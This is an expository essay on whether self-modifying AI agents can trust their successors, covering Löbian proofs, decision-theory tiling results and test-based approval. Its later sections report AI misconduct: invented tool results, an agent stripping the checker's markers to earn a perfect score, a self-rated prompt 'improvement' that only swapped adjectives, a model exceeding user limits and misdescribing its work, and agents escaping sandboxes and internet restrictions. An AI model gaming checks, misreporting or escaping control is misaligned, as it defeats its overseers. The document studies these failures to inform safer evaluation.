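These lines do not require $\varphi$ to be true. If $\varphi$ is $0=1$, then line 7 amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and a system that proved it would also prove $0=1$. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the predecessor's inability to trust its successor's proofs the Löbian obstacle.

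The obstacle is awkward even between an agent and its own assistant. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence $A$. It builds an assistant to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine now knows that $A$ is provable but not that $A$ is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises in the machine's own reasoning, because it may have a short proof that $A$ is provable when the proof of $A$ itself is too long to write out.

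### Acting on less than truth

The machine's designers could let it act on a proof that $A$ is provable. Weaver agrees that this would deal with the assistant and with the very long proof, but he describes two situations in which it would fail. In the first, the machine proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" but cannot prove either one separately, even though both ought to permit the action. In the second, the machine needs to verify that something holds for every number $n$. It can prove that each case is provable but cannot prove the general statement.

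No consistent system of this kind can always infer a general statement from a proof that each of its cases is provable. Take the statement "$g$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$", for any number $g$. If it is true, a calculation can confirm it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, the system proves the statement. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves that the statement is provable for every $g$. If it could then infer that no number encodes a proof of $0=1$, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

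Weaver's solution is to let the machine act when $A$ is assertible, which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. He adds a symbol for this to the language, written here as $\mathrm{As}$, along with axioms that include

$$A \to \mathrm{As}(A), \qquad \mathrm{As}(A \lor B) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{As}(A) \lor \mathrm{As}(B), \qquad \mathrm{As}(\forall n\, A(n)) \leftrightarrow \forall n\, \mathrm{As}(A(n))$$

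He leaves out $\mathrm{As}(A) \to A$, because that axiom would imply that every justification is sound, including those that depend on the axiom itself. He also doesn't assume that a sentence about assertibility must be either true or false. The enlarged system then proves that all its own theorems are assertible.

This is enough for all the situations above. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine can conclude that $A$ is assertible. If it proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable", then $A$ is assertible in either case. If each case of a general statement is provable, each case is assertible, and so is the general statement.

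The drawback is that the machine acts without establishing that $A$ is true. Its designers have to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act. Weaver gives them some grounds for that decision by proving that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The machine cannot use this guarantee itself, because it cannot prove that its axioms are true.

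### Weaker successors and endless trust

A predecessor can also avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. Let $T{+}1$ be $T$ plus the principle that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T{+}2$ add the same principle about $T{+}1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T{+}10$ can trust a successor that reasons in $T{+}9$, which can trust one that reasons in $T{+}8$. After ten changes the agent reasons in $T$ and can't trust any successor that reasons in $T$.

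Each generation can also prove less than the one before. The standard example is a game about a hydra, a branching tree that may grow new heads whenever a player cuts one off. The player always wins eventually, whatever their strategy. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once, while arithmetic with the added principle can prove it for all heights. A predecessor that wanted a more capable successor would therefore have to give it weaker mathematics. Starting with $T{+}\omega$, an infinitely strong system that combines all the systems $T{+}n$, only delays the problem. An agent that reasons in $T{+}\omega$ can only trust a successor that uses $T{+}n$ for some finite $n$, and $n$ then falls with each generation.

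Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an endless series of systems, in which an agent in $T_0$ relies on proofs in $T_1$, an agent in $T_1$ relies on proofs in $T_2$, and so on. The simplest form of this series is inconsistent. The systems differ only in their numbering, so an agent in $T_0$ can turn any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$ by adding one to every index. It could then trust its own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out.

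To prevent this, they let an agent in $T_n$ rely on $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent can check this for any particular $n$ by calculation, but if $T$ is ordinary arithmetic, it can't prove the condition for every $n$, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. The agent therefore has no general method for turning its proofs into proofs in the next system. The resulting series is consistent, so an agent can trust a successor whose mathematics is as strong as its own. However, the agent can also prove that the condition fails for some $n$, so it believes that ZF contains a contradiction.

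An agent that reasons this way can also fail at a simple task. Suppose someone has to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. The agent would rather put it off. Each day it follows this rule: wait if you can prove that someone will press the button later, and otherwise press it now. The agent that takes over the next day follows the same rule. On the first day the agent argues:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
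2. If it presses the button, the task is done.
3. If it waits, it will have proved that someone will press the button later.
4. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
5. So if I wait today, someone will press the button.

The agent waits, the next day's agent waits for the same reason, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each agent's proof depends on the next agent's proof, and none depends on anyone pressing the button. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless series allows this argument because, under their condition, an agent in $T_n$ can prove line 4 for a successor in $T_{n+1}$. Every agent in the series then proves something false and trusts its successor too much, which is the opposite of the problem Löb's theorem causes.

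### Counting the steps

An agent can also trust a successor too easily when it judges the successor by comparison with itself. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows this with a toy model in which a program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose code it sees, as its successor. A program is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. For simplicity, the model lets the program find out instantly whether ordinary arithmetic proves a given statement.

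The post starts with three programs that always say yes to chocolate. The first accepts no successors, which is safe but useless. The second accepts only exact copies of itself, so it would reject a successor whose code differed trivially. The third accepts any program that arithmetic proves to be a winner. It is a winner too, but arithmetic can't prove that, so it rejects a copy of itself.

A more promising program, $X$, accepts $Y$ if arithmetic proves the statement $S$, "if $X$ is a winner, then $Y$ is a winner". $X$ accepts itself, since $S$ is trivial when $Y$ is $X$. But it also accepts every loser. If arithmetic proves $S$, then $X$ accepts $Y$. By the definition of a winner, $X$ can then be a winner only if $Y$ is one too, so $S$ is true. Arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves $\Box S \to S$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $S$, whatever $Y$ is.

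The author repairs this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. $X$ now accepts $Y$ if arithmetic proves, for every $n$, that if $X$ can't lose within $n$ steps then $Y$ can't either. $X$ never refuses chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If arithmetic proves only true statements, no successor that $X$ accepts can lose in one step, so $X$ can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps either, and so on for any number of steps. $X$ accepts itself and every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner. The Löbian argument no longer works because, when $X$ accepts $Y$, we can conclude only that if $X$ is safe for $n+1$ steps then $Y$ is safe for $n$, which is one step short of what $X$ must prove.

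In a comment, the author reports another proposal, emailed by someone named Wei. Under this rule, $X$ accepts $Y$ if arithmetic proves that $Y$ always says yes to chocolate and that $Y$ accepts only successors $X$ would also accept.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had used a similar idea, which they call parametric polymorphism. They add to $T$ a number $\kappa$ about which $T$ contains no other information, and an axiom that allows an agent to trust proofs in the same system at the cost of one step:

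$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

If the successor proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the predecessor can conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$. The axiom holds trivially when $\kappa$ is 0. If the system has a consistent interpretation with $\kappa = n$, it also has one with $\kappa = n+1$, so $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the agent's actions are safe for any number of steps. Every generation uses the same mathematics, unlike in the series of weaker systems.

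It isn't clear what $\kappa$ would stand for in the mind of a real agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe the axiom. Counting safe steps also suits only goals that can fail just at a definite step, such as never refusing chocolate. An agent that must eventually press a button could wait forever without failing at any particular step.

### Trust based on probabilities

A real agent would more likely estimate that its successor's reasoning is good than prove it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that agents who reason probabilistically would trust their successors.

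An agent of this sort needs probabilities for facts that it could work out but hasn't yet. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein treat this problem, called logical uncertainty, separately from Vingean reflection. One solution is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on which statements are true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

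One tiling result covers agents built on logical inductors. On each turn the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of its choices. Given one main assumption, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by letting another algorithm choose for it for a fixed number of turns. The assumption is that, in the long run, the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will choose, even when it imagines that another algorithm made a few of its past choices. The proof uses induction on the number of turns, first showing that the agent trusts itself for one turn. Because later choices matter less and less, the proof rescales utility on every turn to stop the differences from vanishing.

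This result falls short of justifying trust in a smarter successor. The other algorithm must be simple enough for the agent to work out its choices in advance, and it can't respond to the environment. The utility depends only on what the agent does, not on predictions of what it will do, so the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An environment that predicts the agent's choice and penalizes it violates the main assumption and gives the agent a reason to change itself. An agent that forgets its past can also go wrong, because its later self will judge actions without information the agent has now. An agent also gets no feedback about rewrites it never makes, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about them.

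The fixed number of turns is also hard to remove. The agent can trust a long series of turns only if its trust in each one is very reliable, and the number of turns it must consider keeps growing. It therefore doesn't start, even though it believes it would succeed if it continued through every turn, because it isn't sure that it would continue at each one.

### *Understanding Trust*

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust in this sense is always relative to a set of possible modifications, since an agent might not want to change its successor's goals but still want to make it faster.

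The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you \$100, but only if you would have paid the \$10 after heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent using causal decision theory refuses. But before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $\tfrac12 \times 100 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 45$ dollars, so a UDT agent pays. Because a UDT agent already does what it would have committed to, it should have little reason to rewrite itself to make a commitment.

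Dai proposed two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). One of them, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair environment, meaning one where results depend on what the agent outwardly does and not on how it came to do it. They don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation fixes every later action, so the agent never has to trust a later decision.

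UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so the agent is uncertain about its other choices and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times and \$5 for pressing red both times. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. To get a tiling theorem, Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such failures don't arise. The proof of their simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 relies almost entirely on that assumption. They want a proof in which the agent trusts its later choices because of how it will make them.

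Their main theorem comes closer to this. Suppose the warehouse agent can either modify itself in the morning so that it will send any late truck to dock 4 that afternoon, or leave the afternoon's decision open. The theorem relies on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and that action is not itself a modification |
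| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying is worth the same as doing something that looks identical from outside, changes nothing, and comes with the agent choosing the fixed action anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from leaving the later choice to a search for the best pair of actions as from the best pair it can name |
| Action coordination | The later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
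| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose |

The proof compares the value of the modification with the value of leaving the decision open. Let $\hat a$ be the morning action that only looks like the modification, and let $a$ range over actions that modify nothing:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{modify}] &= \mathbb{E}[u \mid \hat a \text{ now, dock 4 later}] \\
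&\le \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now, } a' \text{ later}] \\
&\le \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now, the best pair's action later}] \\
&= \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now, whatever UDT 1.0 picks later}] \\
&= \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now}]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line uses fine-grained fairness. The next line holds because dock 4 can't be better than the best available choice. The last three lines use faith in joint argmax, action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, in that order. The agent therefore never strictly prefers the modification, even though it doesn't know where it will send the truck.

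Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding assumption. Suppose the best plan the agent can name in the morning has an expected value of 65. The assumption requires the agent to expect at least 65 from leaving the decision open until the afternoon. An agent that knew its afternoon calculation might go wrong could reasonably expect only 60, and would then prefer to fix the plan in advance. Only a logically omniscient agent, which already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, could be sure that its later calculation would never go wrong. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this comes close to violating the Vingean requirement, since an agent that can't predict an action will rarely know exactly what the action is worth.

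They describe their results as mathematical sketches and note that the agent has to reason about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. They also consider the limit on self-modification severe, and doubt that anyone can remove it entirely for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change within a finite time. The theorem also covers only a later agent that has the same utility function, prior beliefs and decision rule as the earlier one, and differs only in what it has observed. It therefore gives a reason to leave such an agent alone, but not to install one that reasons better.

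### Attempts to do without omniscience

Demski and colleagues hope to replace omniscience with a version of logical induction, but this is hard to combine with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because the inductor has hardly begun to calculate. The agent needs a way to use what it has worked out since.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the aim with another version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor uses a biased coin, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below $10/11$. If it averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses and pay. An agent should learn from its calculations in the same way, acting on the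 results unless it has a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues only conjecture which conditions would achieve this.

In later work, Demski asks which decision problems are a fair test of a decision theory. He argues that a problem should specify what happens to any decision procedure placed in it. One can then check whether the probabilities given to the agent match how often events happen. UDT does best on any problem where they match, but only if the agent has the right prior for that problem, which the problem doesn't supply. Demski thinks this may be a demanding requirement when a human and an AI system need to trust each other and don't share concepts.

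*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft with no named author, tries to weaken the assumption directly by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by an amount $\varepsilon$. The same steps as before then show that the agent can prefer a modification by at most $\varepsilon$, so the error does not grow in the proof.

An agent that learns from experience can choose among hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward, then check these predictions against the rewards it receives. Under certain conditions, the agent's average error falls to zero over time. The average errors from action coordination and from knowledge of the decision procedure also fall to zero if the agent's probabilities are accurate for the comparisons it uses to make decisions.

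This argument still holds only if what the agent does in one situation is independent of what it does in another. In an example from the draft, an action $a^*$ is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's later response, and another action $a_1$ is worth 0.8 or 0.1. So $a^*$ is better whichever response follows. But suppose that choosing $a^*$ is a sign that the agent will later give the worse response, and choosing $a_1$ is a sign that it will give the better one. The agent then expects 0.2 from $a^*$ and 0.8 from $a_1$, so it chooses $a_1$, the inferior action.

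The draft offers two ways to manage without independence. The agent can settle for the best option among those where the problem doesn't arise, which may not be the best overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This never requires an irreversible modification, because fairness guarantees that an ordinary pair of actions has the same value. The draft claims that the second method removes the need for omniscience but isn't available to an agent that acts only once.

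Even if the proofs are correct, they would not be enough for the warehouse. An average error of zero still allows serious mistakes on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one such mistake could install a successor that ends the series. Trying every pair of actions could also mean trying schedules that injure people. The draft leaves open what happens when the successor uses its own logical inductor, so that two sets of probabilities are involved. A predecessor that builds a smarter successor would normally face this situation. The draft's author suggests that a communication mechanism from Demski's September 2025 manuscript, *Communication & Trust*, might help.

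### Which test these results serve

These results mostly concern outcomes. The Gödel machine and Demski and colleagues' agent consider expected utility, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's predecessor considers whether the successor's actions are safe. Each agent reasons from the successor's design, especially the condition the successor must meet before it acts.

The approval still depends on the successor's expected behaviour, because even a predecessor that is certain of its successor's design has no reason to approve it unless it can also infer "safe" from "proved safe". The clear exception is the chocolate program that accepts only exact copies of itself. It avoids Löb's theorem by comparing code without predicting what the successor will do, but it can never accept an improvement.

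## Testing a successor before approving it

Developers rarely have a proof that a successor will do well, so they run it on a set of tasks and see how it does. Let $\hat S(x)$ be the score that agent $x$ earns on those tasks. A common rule is

$$\text{approve } m \iff \hat S(m(s)) \ge \hat S(s) + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the margin by which the successor must beat its predecessor. A developer can also set a fixed pass mark. This is behavioural authorization with a measured score in place of a forecast. For example, the warehouse agent might install A only if its schedules for last year's orders cost at least 2 per cent less than the old planner's. The agent will choose badly if next year's orders are very different, or if the score leaves out something important.

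### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a self-rewriting system they built, which keeps the aim of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces its proofs with tests. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool that seems sure to help a coding agent can confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

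Each agent in the system is a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system ran for 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
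2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Testing took place in stages to save money. An agent first tried 10 tasks, and if it could still edit code, it tried 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, an agent that solved over 40 per cent and ranked in the top two then tried another 140.

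The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains partly carried over to tasks the system had not used for selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, and the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5 per cent.

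A new agent did not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The line of descent leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, so a rule that approved only improvements would have ended that line at the first drop. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent. It made less progress because one poor change hampered all the later ones.

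The test for entering the archive could be lenient because entry did not put an agent in charge of anything. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits, and all earlier agents remained available. The warehouse agent has less room for error if it hands over the whole building to one successor.

An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of the whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

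Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since changing its own program is a coding task. They don't assume it will be safer, and they warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, self-improvement could amplify undesirable behaviour from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, although one agent cheated.

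### A perfect score without the work

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a long record of earlier tool use to read, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything.

To detect imitated tool calls, their program attached markers to the record of every real call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding invented results and a second for also using real tools in every call to the model.

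In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 averaged 1.67 points after a series of changes that detected invented results and removed them. Agent 114 got the full 2 points after only two changes, but it hadn't solved the problem. Its parent had rewritten the recording code to stop adding the markers that the checker looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

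The problem was visible in the change that produced agent 114. A rule against altering the markers would have rejected the agent regardless of its score, if the system had enforced the rule instead of only stating it in the instructions. Raising the pass mark would not have stopped agent 114, and neither would testing it on new tasks with the same checker.

Agent 114 is not an isolated case. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites work in which the score used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. The survey also describes an experiment in which the tests themselves introduced a fault into Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. Some test tasks involved websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for, so the first agent told the second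 to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds with clean tests.

### Models that test their own revisions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studies what happens when a language model writes the tests, judges the results and decides when to stop. The models could change only their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it in conversations, and then either adopt it as the next version or declare that no further change was worthwhile.

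The study covered Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model completed nine runs. In three it had to improve itself, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had no set goal. The 54 runs included 3,727 test conversations. Runs could last for up to 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

Both Claude models chose to stop in every run, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o chose to stop in only one of its nine runs, and did not stop in the run of 101 versions. It discarded 3.6 per cent of its drafts, while Claude Opus discarded 71.6 per cent. At version 50 of the 101-version run, GPT-4o claimed significant improvements in empathy and cultural insight, but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic".

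Stroganov then checked whether the changes in the improvement runs had any effect. In each of 76 comparisons, the model answered one of its own test questions once with the old prompt and once with the new one. A judge compared the two answers twice, in opposite orders, without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times. Gemini was no longer available for this part.

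| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference | Improvement runs it chose to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 of 3 |

Altogether, the new version won 18 comparisons and lost 16, and the other 42 showed no reliable difference. Half of the wins came from the first change, when the new prompt was compared with no prompt. In the 60 comparisons between one written prompt and the next, the new version won 9 and lost 11, although the models had approved every change.

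The judge was always the model that had written the prompts, so these results show what each model could recognize in its own answers, not which answers were better. GPT-4o's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model never picked the same answer in both orders in 20 comparisons. A judge choosing at random would do so about half the time, so GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. Such a judge could easily miss a real difference that an outside judge would notice.

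Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, or that described repeating a test to find out.

The prompts kept much of the same language about values. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as a value in most runs, starting with the first version, and GPT-4o still used this vocabulary after 100 changes. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped all mention of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. More importantly, Stroganov did not test whether the models behaved according to these values. The comparisons measured which answer served the request better, not which was more honest. A predecessor that approved a new prompt because it still contained the word "honest" would therefore know very little about how its successor would act.

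### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a successor fails at a rate $p$ on situations of the kind it will face. If the predecessor draws $n$ of these situations independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls below 5 per cent when

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the predecessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the successor's failure rate is no more than about $3/n$. For 300 tests, the limit is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 tests in a row would pass less than one time in twenty.

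The number of tests required rises quickly as failures get rarer. To support a limit of one in a million on the failure rate, the predecessor would need three million tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. The warehouse agent would learn much less from replaying 300 almost identical Tuesdays than from running 300 independent tests.

A second calculation applies when the predecessor chooses among several candidates. Suppose it trains 20 versions of B that are equally good, and each has an even chance of meeting the cost target on any given day. It tests each version on a different set of 50 days. The standard deviation of a version's score is

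$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version will therefore appear to meet the target on about 63 per cent of days, though its true rate is only 50 per cent. The predecessor would see a 13-point improvement that is due to chance.

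Something like this may have happened in the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the run but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, at 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. Selection would produce this pattern, but a score on 50 tasks can easily be off by 6 or 7 points by chance, so the drop isn't clear evidence that selection inflated the best agent's score.

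A successor chosen for its test results should be tested again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a procedure that gives the predecessor and the successor the same fresh tasks, then makes an allowance for differences between the tests and real use. This allowance needs independent justification, because the tests can't measure how much they differ from situations they don't include.

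### Situations that the tests leave out

The $3/n$ bound covers only situations like those in the tests. If a fraction $q$ of real situations are of a kind that never appears there, the failure rate in use is

$$(1-q)\,f_{\text{tested}} + q\,f_{\text{untested}}$$

Three hundred tests without a failure limit $f_{\text{tested}}$ to about 1 per cent but place no limit on $f_{\text{untested}}$. If 2 per cent of days are of an untested kind and the successor fails on all of them, its overall failure rate could be nearly 3 per cent. Testing the winner on fresh tasks of the same kind removes the effect of luck in selection, but it still doesn't limit $f_{\text{untested}}$.

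Testing could change the warehouse agent's decision about B. The agent rejected B because it had a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, but would install it if that chance were below about 3.2 per cent. Suppose the fault would cause a failure on 2 per cent of test days. A faulty B would then get through 300 test days without a failure with probability $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.2 per cent. A clean record would therefore reduce the chance of the fault from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and the agent should install B.

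Now suppose the fault appears only when a dock floods, and none of the 300 days included a flood. A faulty B would pass as often as a sound one, so the chance of a fault would still be 5 per cent and the agent should still reject B. The agent doesn't know which kind of fault B might have, although B's training could provide some evidence.

A better score also doesn't show whether the successor can do anything new. Lu demonstrates this with a program that repairs small logic circuits written as code. When the program used its past mistakes to guide its search, it needed about 10 attempts on average instead of 1,094, but it could solve only the same 2,187 tasks. Letting it edit more of the code increased the number of tasks it could solve from 81 to 2,187. Either change might raise a benchmark score, but the second deserves more testing because the successor can then produce results that its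 predecessor could not.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but decided in September not to release the new model because of its test results. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing difficult tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

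The model was also less reliable at describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify those evaluations. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain describes a trade-off between safety and other aims.

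The case shows why a predecessor should compare several scores separately. A single average could have risen because GPT-6.1 completed more tasks, even though it exceeded its authority more often. The tests didn't show why it did so more often, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the training pause and the cancelled release were separate decisions. OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

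OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model's advantages in professional work but gives no results for the two safety evaluations, so it isn't clear from that report how far OpenAI fixed the problem. The new model may also play a larger part in building its own successors. InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

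### Finding faults that nobody anticipated

Testing has a risk that reading code does not, because the predecessor has to run a successor it hasn't yet approved. Digital Trends describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test can therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent, unless the predecessor can contain the successor. Passing once also doesn't guarantee that later versions are safe, so they need their own tests to catch gradual drift.

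The main argument for testing is that it can reveal faults nobody thought to rule out. A proof or a rule about admissible changes covers only the properties someone chose in advance. Someone designing a coding agent probably wouldn't have begun with a rule against inventing the results of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues discovered that fault by looking at what the model did. Similarly, a rule that required GPT-5.1 to keep its stated values would have allowed it to write longer and longer prompts, but the comparisons with earlier versions showed that its answers were often getting worse.

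Testers can also notice faults that the score leaves out. Suppose A's schedules are cheap and keep people away from forklifts, but leave frozen food on a warm dock for two hours. A changes only the planner, so it would pass a rule that protects the objective and the evaluator. It would also score well, because the written objective doesn't include temperature. But a warehouse worker who reviewed a week of A's schedules would probably see the problem.

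## Approving only changes that preserve a fixed core

Transformation authorization works only if someone specifies the property that changes must preserve and the predecessor can check for it. McFadzean's kernel proposal is the most explicit attempt to work this out. He published it himself, and there seems to be no independent criticism of it in print. But logicians' and computer scientists' results on closely related problems help test its main claims.

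### The kernel and its theorem

An ordinary expected-utility agent can score any change it thinks of. McFadzean's agent uses a partial evaluation function, which gives no value at all for some changes. Let $S$ be the set of states the agent can be in and $M$ the set of changes it can propose. In the notation of *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, the function and the set of admissible changes are

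$$E : S \times M \rightharpoonup \mathbb{R}, \qquad \mathrm{Adm}(s) = \{\, m \in M : E(s,m) \text{ is defined} \,\}$$

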